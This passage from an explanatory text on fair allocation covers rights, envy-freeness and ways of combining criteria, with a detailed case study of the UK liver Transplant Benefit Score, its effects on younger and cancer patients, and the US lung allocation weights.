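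Hart shows that every form of limited aggregation has some inconsistency of this kind, but denies that this is a reason to reject the view. Values often cannot simply be added together. One bookend is worth little without the other, and a football team with better players in every position can lose to a team that plays well together. Hart does reject versions in which adding more and stronger claims to the winning group makes it lose. Even if Hart is right, the inconsistency is a practical problem for an allocation system, because two hospitals with the same patients and the same rule could help different people if one decides ward by ward and the other decides for all wards together.

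### Rights as constraints

Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries for criminal verdicts, because a defendant's right to a proper trial does not depend on how strong anyone else's case is. A right understood as a constraint excludes certain actions, whatever good they would do. In the van example, if a promise gives Cal a right to Tuesdays, the system removes every timetable that breaks the promise before applying its formula. If option 1 breaks the promise, the sum rule selects option 2.

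Subtracting a penalty for the broken promise is weaker than a constraint, because a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. With a penalty of 20 points, the total for option 1 falls to 140, below the 145 for option 2, but option 1 would lead again if it gave Ana another 6 points. A constraint would rule out option 1 however much Ana gained. Constraints can also conflict. If the company had promised Tuesdays to Ben as well, no timetable would keep every promise, so the designer needs to rank the promises or specify what the system does when it can't keep them all.

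Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, give a more general argument for protecting individuals. They follow Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. They also cite Christine Korsgaard's argument that things are always good for somebody, so a total of what is good for different people may be good for no one. If Adam would enjoy something more than Eve would, giving it to him is still worse for Eve. This explains why a large total does not by itself justify a loss to Eve, but it does not help a system decide which of them should get something only one can have, because giving it to Eve would be worse for Adam.

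### The liberal paradox

Rights can also conflict with the Pareto condition. Sen proved this in 1970, with an example about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A similar case can arise with the van. Suppose its free seat could take either Ana or Ben to a political rally. Ana admires the speaker and Ben does not. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Ana: Ben goes, Ana goes, nobody goes.
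- Ben: nobody goes, Ben goes, Ana goes.

Ana would most like Ben to hear the speech, and Ben would rather sit through it than let Ana enjoy it. If each has the right to decide whether to go when the other stays at home, respecting Ben's right means ranking "nobody goes" above "Ben goes", and respecting Ana's means ranking "Ana goes" above "nobody goes". But both prefer "Ben goes" to "Ana goes", so the Pareto condition requires that ranking too, and every outcome ends up below another.

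Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such a cycle if it accepts all combinations of preferences, satisfies the Pareto condition and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. Comparing welfare between people removes Arrow's impossibility but not this one, because the Pareto condition and these rights conflict whatever the welfare numbers are. The result also complicates the advice to begin by removing Pareto-dominated options, because that step would remove "Ana goes", the only outcome that overrides neither person's right.

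One response is to ignore preferences about other people's private choices. Ana's wish to educate Ben then has no weight, but the designer has to decide which preferences count as meddling, and this can't be determined from the rankings alone. Another is to let Ana and Ben trade their rights, so that Ben agrees to go if Ana stays at home, but someone would then have to make Ben keep his word. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that rights limit the available outcomes and social preferences rank only those that remain. Ana then goes to the rally, and the designer accepts an outcome that both of them like less than another. The case for accepting it is stronger if their preferences come from disapproval of each other's choices than if they reflect a loss of welfare.

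### Freedom from envy

An allocation is envy-free if no recipient would rather have another's share. This means vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of people i and j, where Aᵢ is person i's share and vᵢ measures what a share is worth to that person. Each comparison uses only one person's scale, so the test doesn't require comparing welfare between people. For the van, it does require knowing what Ana's hours would be worth to Ben.

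Hosseini and Khanna give an example with three goods and two people, whom we will call Ana and Ben. Ana values the goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. The value of several goods is the sum of their separate values.

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's value for her share, and for Ben's | Ben's value for his share, and for Ana's | Who envies whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 45, 20 | 40, 35 | Nobody |
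| First and third | Second | 80, 20 | 40, 60 | Ben envies Ana |
| First | Second and third | 45, 55 | 65, 35 | Ana envies Ben |
| Third | First | 35, 45 | 35, 25 | Ana envies Ben |

The allocation in the first row is envy-free but leaves the third good unused. No allocation of all three goods is envy-free. Each person values the three together at 100, so each needs a share worth at least 50 to avoid envying the other. No single good is worth that much to either person, so each would need at least two goods, and there are only three.

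The sum and product rules select the second row, and the worst-off rule selects the third. In the last row, both people have a welfare of 35, yet Ana envies Ben, so equal welfare doesn't guarantee freedom from envy. If we triple all of Ben's numbers, the sum rule gives him everything, but the last column stays the same.

Leaving the third good unused is wasteful, since either person could have it without taking anything from the other. Handing out nothing is also envy-free, a difficulty Broome's theory shares. Economists and computer scientists therefore often use a weaker test. An allocation is envy-free up to one good if any envy would disappear after removing some single good from the envied share. The second and third rows both pass. In the second, Ana's share without the first good would be worth only 25 to Ben, who values his own share at 40.

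In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2016), Ioannis Caragiannis and five co-authors proved that the product rule always passes this test when values add up as they do here and the rule can give everyone something. Suppose Ben would still envy Ana whichever good we removed from her share. At least one good in her share makes up at least as large a fraction of the share's value for Ben as it does for Ana. If we move that good to Ben, he still values his new share less than Ana's old one. The good therefore makes up a larger fraction of Ben's new share, by his values, than it did of Ana's old share, by hers. Ben's proportional gain then outweighs Ana's proportional loss and the product rises, so the original allocation did not have the highest product.

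The result provides a justification for the product rule that doesn't depend on bargaining or on comparing people's welfare. The rule also prevents waste, because an allocation with the highest product cannot be Pareto-dominated. But the test is weak when a single good matters a great deal. If there is only one kidney, giving it to anyone passes, because removing it leaves nothing to envy. A lottery can help in such cases. If Ana gets the first good, Ben gets the second and a coin toss decides who gets the third, Ana's prospect is worth 47.5 to Ben and his own is worth 52.5. Ana also prefers her own prospect, so neither envies the other before the toss, and no good is wasted.

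Envy-freeness also gives everyone the same standing. If Cal needs the van for dialysis, Ben may envy Cal's larger share, and a rule that removes Ben's envy would take hours from Cal, who has the stronger claim. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, observes that research on fair division usually gives everyone equal priority. The central question in allocating housing or organs is who should have priority and why.

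### Different principles for different goods

Das draws on the political theorist Jon Elster, whose book *Local Justice* (1992) studied how institutions allocate scarce goods and burdens. These institutions rarely apply one theory to everything. Some use queues, and others use age, status or influence. Some schools have used lotteries to admit students. What people deserve can also matter. For example, American transplant rules give priority to people who have donated an organ.

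Three of the principles depend on welfare. Suppose a support programme has one place, which would raise Ana's welfare from 20 to 35, Ben's from 45 to 75 or Cal's from 70 to 90. Ana should get the place under the principle of greatest need, which much of the American homelessness system uses. Ben should get it under the principle of greatest improvement, which is familiar from battlefield medicine. Cal should get it under the principle of highest final welfare, which a selective school follows when it admits whoever will do best afterwards.

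With a single place, choosing the greatest improvement is the same as applying the sum rule, but the two can differ when there are several kinds of help. Suppose there is one place on an intensive programme, which would raise Ana's welfare by 30 or Ben's by 25, and one on a basic programme, which would raise Ana's by 28 or Ben's by 5. Choosing the largest single improvement first puts Ana on the intensive programme and leaves Ben the basic one, for a total of 35, whereas the sum rule would swap them, for a total of 53.

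Local practice is evidence of what people have found workable, but not proof that it is fair. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee choosing who would get dialysis relied heavily on judgements of social worth that favoured people of higher economic status. Das also warns that a series of decisions can each seem fair locally and still leave one group badly off overall. People also change their behaviour in response to the rules. Some applicants for homelessness services in Los Angeles have reportedly misstated their circumstances to get a better score.

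A principle's welfare scores can leave out some of the reasons for it. Organ waiting lists commonly favour the sickest patients, although transplanting less sick patients earlier might produce better results overall. Das explains that passing over the sickest would make people feel that society could abandon a person, and that people consider this feeling harmful even to those who never need a transplant.

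## What happened when one criterion decided who was offered a liver

Until 2018, a liver donated in Britain went first to the local transplant centre, whose doctors gave it to the sickest of their patients who matched it for size and blood group. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced a national list for about half of all donated livers. For most adults on the list, a computer predicts how much longer each would live with the liver on offer than without a transplant, and the person with the largest predicted gain gets the offer.

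In the first two years, fewer people died while waiting for a liver. But younger patients ended up waiting much longer than older ones, and patients with liver cancer rarely reached the top of the ranking.

### Need, utility and benefit

The working group that designed the scheme aimed for the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival, counted from the day a patient joined the list. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered three possible goals, called need, utility and benefit. These apply the principles of greatest need, highest final welfare and greatest improvement, respectively, to years of life.

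Suppose three patients match the same liver. Dee is 66 and can expect to live 1 year without it and 10 years with it. Eli is 30 and can expect 3 years without it and 33 with it. Flo is 25 and can expect 8 years without it and 36 with it. Dee gets the liver under need, because she would die soonest without it. Flo gets it under utility, because she would live longest with it. Eli gets it under benefit, and so under the sum rule, because it would add 30 years to Eli's life, compared with 28 for Flo and 9 for Dee.

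Allocating livers by need is easy to understand, and doctors can predict fairly well who will die without a transplant, but the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards. Allocating by utility gets the most use from each liver but leaves the sickest to die waiting, and survival after a transplant is hard to predict. Allocating by benefit is a compromise between the two that requires predicting survival both with and without a transplant. The British Liver Trust says its success is the hardest to measure.

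None of the three goals includes time already spent waiting, and the British Liver Trust explains that research shows counting it does not help to achieve any of them. This is a good reason to leave waiting time out of a prediction, but it does not address the view that a long wait gives a person a claim to a liver.

NHS Blood and Transplant compared the goals in a simulation, using 1,287 registrations and 629 donors from 2013.

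| Scheme | Patients who died or became too ill for a transplant | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regional scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Allocating livers by utility produced fewer years of life than allocating them by need, because utility does not account for how long people would have lived without a transplant. Need and benefit led to the same number of deaths, but benefit produced 75 more patient-years, or 1.4 per cent. NHS Blood and Transplant chose benefit. However, its survival models stopped at five years, so the comparison did not count any life beyond that.

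### How the score ranks patients

For each liver, the computer estimates two survival curves for every eligible patient, one with that liver and one without a transplant. A survival curve shows what proportion of similar patients are still alive at each later date, and the area under it is the average time they live. If half of a group died after exactly one year and the other half lived past five, the average over five years would be 3 years. The Transplant Benefit Score is the area between the two curves:

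score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant.

The liver's own characteristics affect the first term, so the ranking of patients can change from one liver to the next.

The original score used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 and 6. Its patient facts include age, type of disease, blood test results and the size of any tumours, but not pain, exhaustion or the ability to work. Its donor facts include age and diabetes.

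NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper, explains how statisticians built the models. They used 4,827 registrations from 2006 to 2012 to model survival without a transplant, and 3,484 transplants from the same years to model survival afterwards. Each model starts from a baseline curve for a typical patient, such as a 51-year-old man with alcoholic liver disease. Each difference between a real patient and this one multiplies the risk of death by some factor, which raises or lowers the curve. Patients with liver cancer have separate models.

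Doctors had usually transplanted the sickest patients first, so the records didn't show how long those patients would have lived without a new liver. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. The last three years of the waiting-list curve were also based on few observations, because within two years most people had received a transplant, died or left the list.

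Many transplants do not depend on the score. Super-urgent patients come first. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to individual centres, where doctors choose the recipient. People with certain rarer conditions, called variant syndromes, have a separate list ordered by waiting time, which now receives 10 per cent of the livers that reach this stage, by random draw. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports about 6,600 liver transplants since the scheme began. About 2,400 of them followed an offer to a patient ranked by the score.

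### What a five-year limit leaves out

The next table applies a five-year limit to Dee, Eli and Flo. The numbers are invented, but 4.5 years is close to the real average after a transplant.

| | Dee, 66 | Eli, 30 | Flo, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime gain from the transplant, in years | 9 | **30** | 28 |
| Years alive out of the next five, with the transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without it | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
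| Gain that the score counts | **3.5** | 2 | 0.5 |

The limit removes 28 of Eli's 30 years and 5.5 of Dee's 9, so the score now ranks Dee first, as the need rule would. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the same thing happened in the real scheme. About 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so the first term of the score is nearly the same for everyone, and the ranking depends mostly on how soon each person would die without a transplant.

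A somewhat longer limit might not be enough to put Eli first. Suppose the score counted ten years, and Dee could expect to live for 7.5 of them with a transplant and Eli for 9. Their gains would be 6.5 and 6 years, so Dee would still come first. Eli overtakes her only when the limit is long enough that his advantage over her in expected survival is larger with a transplant than without one.

The designers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. PSC Support, a group representing people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, objected three years before the launch. Doctors typically diagnose this bile duct disease in patients in their twenties or thirties. Writing for the group in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, Walmsley (2015) supported benefit in principle but warned that the limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The official predictions already showed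 that fewer young people, fewer cancer patients and fewer people with this disease would receive a liver within a year of joining the list. Walmsley asked for at least three scheduled opportunities to modify the scheme in its first five years, and for an assessment of its effect on younger patients.

Researchers later calculated the score for patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, supplementing the records with synthetic data. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. Patients aged 60 or over were as ill as patients aged 25 to 49 on three standard measures of severity, but the two groups had very different scores.

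| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups differ by 26 days with a transplant and by 598 days without one, so almost all of the gap in scores comes from the waiting-list model. The 861-day figure also depends partly on the curve beyond two years, where data were scarce. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while still too well to meet the normal criteria for joining the list, but many younger patients had to be severely ill to score as high. The American and Eurotransplant programmes did not rank patients by age.

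This study examined predictions, not who received livers, but waiting times changed in the same direction. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days.

### Cancer patients and the 2022 revision

The models also implausibly predicted that if two patients were alike except that one had liver cancer, the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) used the case to argue for more transparency. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the separate models were responsible, since the cancer patients in the records may have been healthier in other ways. The error became visible only when someone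 entered the same patient in both models.

In the scheme's first full year, cancer patients made up 21 per cent of registrations and received 12 per cent of the transplants that NHS Blood and Transplant studied when it revised the score. One cause was a seemingly minor choice about registration dates. The models included the year a patient joined the list, so the designers had to assign a past year to all new patients. They chose the earliest, which was 2006 for most patients and 2009 for those with cancer. In a simulation with updated records, switching from the earliest year to the latest raised the proportion of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first from 3 to 21 per cent.

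A working group compared 14 versions of the score. It rejected those that put a cancer patient first for fewer than 10 per cent of livers, and two others that did so for 23 and 24 per cent. It finally recommended a version with new baseline curves for survival without a transplant, based on published research. In simulation, this version put a cancer patient first for 15 per cent of livers. There were 48 deaths, compared with 49 under the original score, but patient-years fell from 4,086 to 3,886.

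The group therefore accepted about 5 per cent fewer predicted years of life to give cancer patients better access. It could defend this as a correction, because a very low share for cancer patients suggested that the model was wrong. But the score was supposed to follow only one criterion, and the group was also using a second, a reasonable share for each diagnosis, to choose between versions of it.

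The group also forecast that patients aged 17 to 49 would receive 131 of 556 transplants under the new version, down from 156 of 559 in the comparison year, because cancer patients tend to be older. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group will inevitably disadvantage another. This is true whenever the number of livers is fixed, and it also applies to the adjustments that produced the existing ranking.

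### The case for the scheme

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared national records from before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer from the day they joined it, and survival after transplantation did not get worse. Allen and colleagues conclude that the scheme achieved its objectives.

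According to the study of Scottish patients, a larger share of livers also went to older patients rather than younger ones, and death rates became equal across the age range. Someone who thinks fairness requires an equal risk of dying on the waiting list can therefore regard the scheme as fairer than the previous one, even though waiting times became more unequal.

Younger patients can reply that waiting harms them even when they survive it. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement with six other patient organisations, accepts that fewer people have died waiting. But it describes someone who waited over three years for a transplant at 39, became too ill to work by the second year and had to restart a career from nothing. Another patient, who received a liver at 27, had made a plan to end their life if it got any worse. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told BBC News that younger patients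 deteriorate on the list, which makes a successful operation less likely. Walmsley pointed out in 2015 that people with primary sclerosing cholangitis face a growing risk of cancer.

The fall in deaths is also hard to credit to the score alone, because a national list replaced the regional ones on the same day. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list helped by reaching very ill patients in regions that had been poorly served. The longer record is less clear than that of the first two years. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The pandemic disrupted transplantation during this period, so the bad years do not show that the score failed.

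Critics of the benefit scheme also need to identify a better one. In the 2013 simulation, the old scheme and the utility scheme each led to nearly twice as many deaths as the benefit scheme, but the difference between the need and benefit schemes was much smaller. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the benefit scheme to BBC News by saying that the service must prevent deaths on the list and "transplant those who are most in need", which is an argument for allocating by need. If that was the goal, the five-year limit did much less damage, but the designers had little reason to add a model of survival after the transplant.

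### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme in time for its seventh year. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report of September 2025, sets out several of the recommendations:

- Rank patients by need, but measure need by more than the risk of death. The score could include quality of life and clinical factors beyond the standard blood tests.
- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
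- Introduce an appeals process for patients who dispute their priority, and give standard extra points to people with certain diagnoses.
- Provide a tool that shows people how the system calculates their score.

Leaving age out could lead to additional deaths. If older patients really do die sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, a score that ignores age will miss some of the people in most danger. The reviewers would be accepting some additional deaths in return for treating equally ill people alike. If the difference comes mainly from weak data, there will be fewer such deaths. Narayanan and colleagues dislike removing age and would rather collect better data or set a target for the age distribution of recipients, though they think removal may be easier to defend to the public.

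The reviewers found no well-tested tool to measure quality of life for this purpose. The designers would also have to decide whether to consider it during the wait or after the transplant. Giving priority to people who suffer badly while they wait would help a patient whose itching prevents sleep. Multiplying the years after a transplant by their expected quality, as some health systems do, can put disabled people lower on the list.

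NHS Blood and Transplant has been slow to make recommended changes. According to PSC Support, the review found that the service had still not made some adjustments to the scheme more than five years after agreeing to them. The policy that took effect in October 2025 kept the score, with age among its inputs. The next month, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported that work on the effects of the review's recommendations was under way. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had served on the working group that revised the score and had co-written the letter about the score's implausible output. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the score as the current method.

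### Wrong goal, bad proxy or no exceptions

The complaints about the scheme concern three faults that are easy to confuse because each can leave the same patient without a liver. One way to separate them is to imagine that the computer could predict perfectly how long each patient would live with and without a transplant.

Some complaints would then disappear, because Eli would rank above Dee and cancer would no longer appear to prolong anyone's life. These complaints arise because the designers used a five-year prediction as a proxy for the life each patient would gain, and that proxy could reverse the order of two patients. The remedy is a better measure, based on longer records or a careful estimate of survival beyond the recorded years.

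A second criterion would hide this fault without fixing it. If NHS Blood and Transplant reserved a fixed share of livers for patients under 40, more young people would get transplants, but the score would still rank them against each other by five-year gain. Eli would rank above Flo for the same poor reason that Dee ranked above Eli. Eli also has the larger lifetime gain here, but with other patients the order could be wrong.

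An American health-risk score had the same kind of fault. Hospitals used it to select patients for extra care. Few people objected to the goal of giving that care to those who needed it most, but the score used predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that this disadvantaged Black patients. The health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting illness instead of cost greatly reduced the bias.

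Other complaints about the liver scheme would remain even if its predictions were perfect. The patient who cannot sleep for itching would get no extra priority, and neither would someone who had waited three years. Dee would also have a new complaint, because she would die within a year while the liver went to Eli, who could have waited longer. If suffering, waiting time and urgency ought to matter, extra years of life are the wrong goal, or at least an incomplete one. This is the fault that a second criterion can fix. For instance, the scheme could add points for suffering or give priority to anyone whose risk of death passes a certain level.

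Whether the goal is wrong depends on what people think liver allocation should achieve. Narayanan and colleagues note that many people would give more help to patients whose illness began through no fault of their own. Heaton made a similar point about patients born with liver disease. But a designer who accepts this has to decide how much priority to take from someone who drank, a task Narayanan and colleagues doubt any committee would want. They accept that maximising benefit may be the right aim, as long as the public chooses it and officials don't adopt it just because it is easy to calculate.

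Finally, even with a sound goal and a good measure, a score can fail a patient whose condition is too unusual to be well represented in the records. Sarah Meredith, who needed a liver because of a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, was 31 when she told BBC News that she had waited two years for one. According to Narayanan and colleagues, she discovered by accident that a score determined her place on the list, then learned that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. Britain has had a National Appeals Panel for liver transplants since 2011, but Meredith was already on the list, and the panel considers patients who fall outside the criteria for joining it (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*).

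A second criterion would not reliably help her, because it would also be a general rule and might overlook the same unusual facts. She needed someone with the authority to examine her case and change her priority. The livers that go directly to transplant centres already give doctors some of this authority, and PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some of its members. It wants centres to keep control of those livers until the revised system has proved fair. An appeals panel would need its own limits, because moving one patient up the list moves others down, and those patients would not be present to object.

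## Combining several criteria in one rule

The working group that revised the British liver score considered both years of life and a reasonable share for each diagnosis, but included only years of life in its formula. A designer who wants several criteria in the formula can combine them in four basic ways: weight them and add them up, rank them in strict order of priority, set a floor or cap and pursue another goal within it, or switch from one rule to another when the sacrifice grows too large.

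### Weighted mixtures

A designer who mixes criteria must decide how much of one to give up for a gain in another. If the rule gives weight γ to the lowest welfare and 1 − γ to the average, it selects option 2 for the van when γ is between 0.17 and 0.71. At the lower limit, Cal's 25-point gain from moving from option 1 to option 2, once weighted, just offsets the weighted 5-point fall in the average.

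The effect of γ depends on the scales of the criteria it combines. If the designer mixes the lowest welfare with the total instead of the average, option 2 wins when γ is between 0.375 and 0.88, so a γ of 0.3 now selects option 1. The effect also depends on the size of the group. With a weight of 0.3 on the lowest welfare and 0.7 on the average, a point for the worst-off rider counts 2.3 times as much as a point for anyone else when there are three riders, and 44 times as much when there are a hundred. A company that tests γ on a small fleet and keeps it for a large one therefore changes how much priority its rule gives the worst-off rider.

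Mixtures also cannot select some compromises. Suppose that instead of option 2 the company had a timetable that gave Ana 69, Ben 45 and Cal 24. Its average and lowest welfare both lie between those of options 1 and 3, but no value of γ selects it, because it beats option 1 only when γ is above 0.34 and option 3 only when γ is below 0.26. A rule that requires a welfare of at least 20 for each person and then picks the highest total would select it.

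### Strict orders of priority

A strict order compares options on the first criterion and uses the second only to break ties. If the lowest welfare comes first and total welfare second, the van company gets option 3. The total has no influence, because no two timetables leave the worst-off rider at the same level. Under a strict order, even a trivial gain on the first criterion outweighs any loss on the later ones. A timetable that gave Ana and Ben 39 each and Cal 38.5 would replace option 3, although it would take 6 points from Ana and 1 from Ben to give Cal half a point.

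Lung allocation in the United States used an order of this kind until 2023. The system sorted candidates into 36 classes by distance, blood type and age, and compared their medical scores only within a class (Miller and Alcorn, 2021, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*). A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank below a much healthier one at 249.

Treating small differences as ties loosens the priority order among criteria but can make the rule inconsistent. Suppose the company compares timetables by their lowest welfare level, treats differences of up to 5 points as ties, and breaks ties by total welfare. Three timetables have lowest levels of 30, 34 and 38 and totals of 150, 140 and 130. The first beats the second and the second beats the third on total welfare, but the third beats the first on the lowest level. The company can avoid this cycle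 by comparing every timetable with the best available lowest level, which is 38. Timetables at 33 or above then tie, and the second wins on total welfare. But adding a fourth timetable with a lowest level of 39.5 and a total of 100 raises the cutoff to 34.5. The second then no longer qualifies, and the third wins, even though the only change was to add a timetable that doesn't win.

Strict priority works better when the first criterion is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a timetable keeps the promise to Cal. Das gives the example of homeless shelters that prioritize people fleeing domestic violence. Many applicants tie on the first criterion, so the second also affects who gets a place.

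### Floors and caps

A floor rules out any option that leaves someone below a set level, however much others would gain. Differences above that level matter only if they affect the second goal. If every rider must have at least 35 points and the company then maximises the total, it chooses option 2. Raising the floor to 36 excludes option 2, so the company chooses option 3 and the total falls from 145 to 123. A small measurement error can have the same effect, because the company would reject option 2 under a floor of 35 if it recorded Cal's welfare as 34.9. No timetable meets a floor above 38, so the designer must also specify what the system does when no option qualifies.

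This cliff is reasonable if Cal's circumstances change just as sharply at the floor, for example if Cal can reach dialysis with 36 points but not with 35. Otherwise, the designer can subtract a penalty for each point below the floor instead of forbidding options that fall below it. With a floor of 36 and a penalty of k points for each missing point, option 2 wins for any k between 0.6 and 22. This removes the cliff, but the designer now has to state an exchange rate, k, which the strict floor did not require.

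A cap can protect the total in the same way. If the company may give up at most 10 per cent of the highest total and must then choose the best option for the worst-off rider, it selects option 2. With a cap of 9 per cent, it selects option 1, and Cal gets 10 points instead of 35.

Recipients can also have different floors. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, because an organ that suits nobody in one region may suit a patient elsewhere. But a rule that maximises the total for all patients can take so many organs from a region with many donors that its own patients do worse than before. Okada's procedure approximates, as closely as the designer likes, the highest total that leaves each region at least as well off as it was alone. This floor keeps regions from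 leaving, but it also preserves the advantage of a region that started with more donors, much as Ana's car improved her position under the product rule.

### Switching between rules

The worst-off rule is hardest to defend when the worst-off person is very expensive to help. A health service that followed it might spend its whole budget on a patient whom no treatment can improve much. In 2012 the operations researchers John Hooker and H. P. Williams proposed a rule that gives priority to the worst off until the sacrifice becomes too large, and then maximises the total. For n people, it ranks outcomes by

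(n − 1)Δ + the sum over everyone of max(uᵢ − Δ, m),

where uᵢ is person i's welfare, m is the lowest welfare and Δ is a threshold that the designer chooses. People within Δ points of the bottom count as if they were at the bottom, so the best way to raise the score is to raise the lowest level. People further up count for their own welfare minus Δ, so their gains count point for point. When Δ is zero this is the sum rule, and when Δ is very large it is the worst-off rule.

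The first part of the formula is the same for every van timetable, so we can ignore it. With Δ at 20, the options score 120, 110 and 114, and option 1 wins. With Δ at 25, they score 110, 105 and 114, and option 3 wins. The winner changes at Δ = 23, and option 2 never wins. Under option 2, Ben is only 15 points above Cal, so at most values of Δ that would rule out option 1, the formula also doesn't count anything Ben has above Cal's level.

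| Way of combining criteria | Option 1 wins | Option 2 wins | Option 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the lowest welfare, the rest on the average | Below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.71 | Above 0.71 |
| Lowest welfare first, then the total | Never | Never | Always |
| Floor for everyone, then the highest total | Up to 10 | Above 10, up to 35 | Above 35, up to 38 |
| Cap on the share of the total given up, then the highest minimum | Below 9.4% | 9.4% to 23.1% | Above 23.1% |
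| Switching threshold Δ | Below 23 | Never | Above 23 |

Under the switching rule, moving points from a better-off person to a worse-off one can lower the score, even if the recipient remains worse off. Suppose Ana has 60 points, Ben 30 and Cal 10, and Δ is 23. Moving 10 points from Ana to Ben lowers the score by 3, because every point Ana loses counts, but the first 3 points Ben gains don't, since they leave him within 23 points of Cal. The rule therefore violates the principle that such transfers make an outcome better, or at least no worse. A designer might accept this when the main worry is that one recipient could absorb everything. For the van, where a moderate compromise is available, it is a good reason to choose another method.

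### The price of fairness

Engineers often judge these combinations by how much of the total they give up. The price of fairness is

(highest possible total − total under the fairness rule) ÷ highest possible total.

For the van, the price of fairness is 15/160 (about 9 per cent) under the product rule and 37/160 (about 23 per cent) under the worst-off rule.

Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis proved in 2011 that this price has an upper limit under certain assumptions. Everyone's welfare starts from zero, everyone could reach the same highest level if the system served only them, and the system can mix any two outcomes in any proportion. With n recipients, the price is then at most

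- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for the product rule;
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for the worst-off rule.

For three recipients, the limits are about 18 per cent for the product rule and 25 per cent for the worst-off rule. The network with one long and two short connections meets the assumptions, and the product rule reduces its total by 16.7 per cent and the worst-off rule by exactly 25. The limits rise quickly with the size of the group, to 47 and 67 per cent for ten recipients and 81 and 96 per cent for a hundred, so they guarantee little for a large system.

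The van example does not meet the assumptions, because the riders' best levels differ (90, 60 and 38) and the company has only four fixed timetables. If we multiply Ana's numbers by ten, the product and worst-off rules select the same options as before, but the loss in total benefit rises to 29 and 46 per cent of the maximum, respectively. Both losses are above the limits for three people.

The name also suggests that the total is what matters and that fairness is an expense. We could just as well calculate how much the worst-off rider loses under the sum rule, which is 28 of the 38 points Cal could have had, or 74 per cent. The price is more useful for comparing two fairness rules that a designer already finds acceptable. Das reports a study with Nguyen and Garnett which found that the price was often lower for helping whoever would improve most than for helping the most vulnerable first.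 They suggest that this partly explains why societies accept battlefield-style triage in short emergencies.

### The American lung score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets transplant policy in the United States, replaced its 36 classes of lung candidates with a weighted mixture of criteria in March 2023. For each lung, a computer rates every candidate on each criterion, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results. The candidate with the highest score gets the first offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the ones that took effect in May 2026.

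| Criterion | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a match hard to find | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 when registered | 20 | 18.89 |
| Donated an organ in the past | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

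To set the original weights, OPTN first had researchers work out what weights the old policy had implied. They found that closeness to the donor had counted for 81 per cent of an adult's priority, while medical need and benefit together had counted for 10 per cent. OPTN then invited patients, professionals and the public to compare pairs of criteria. The 196 people who responded gave high priority to children, survival before and after a transplant, and people who are hard to match. They wanted closeness to count for about 10 per cent.

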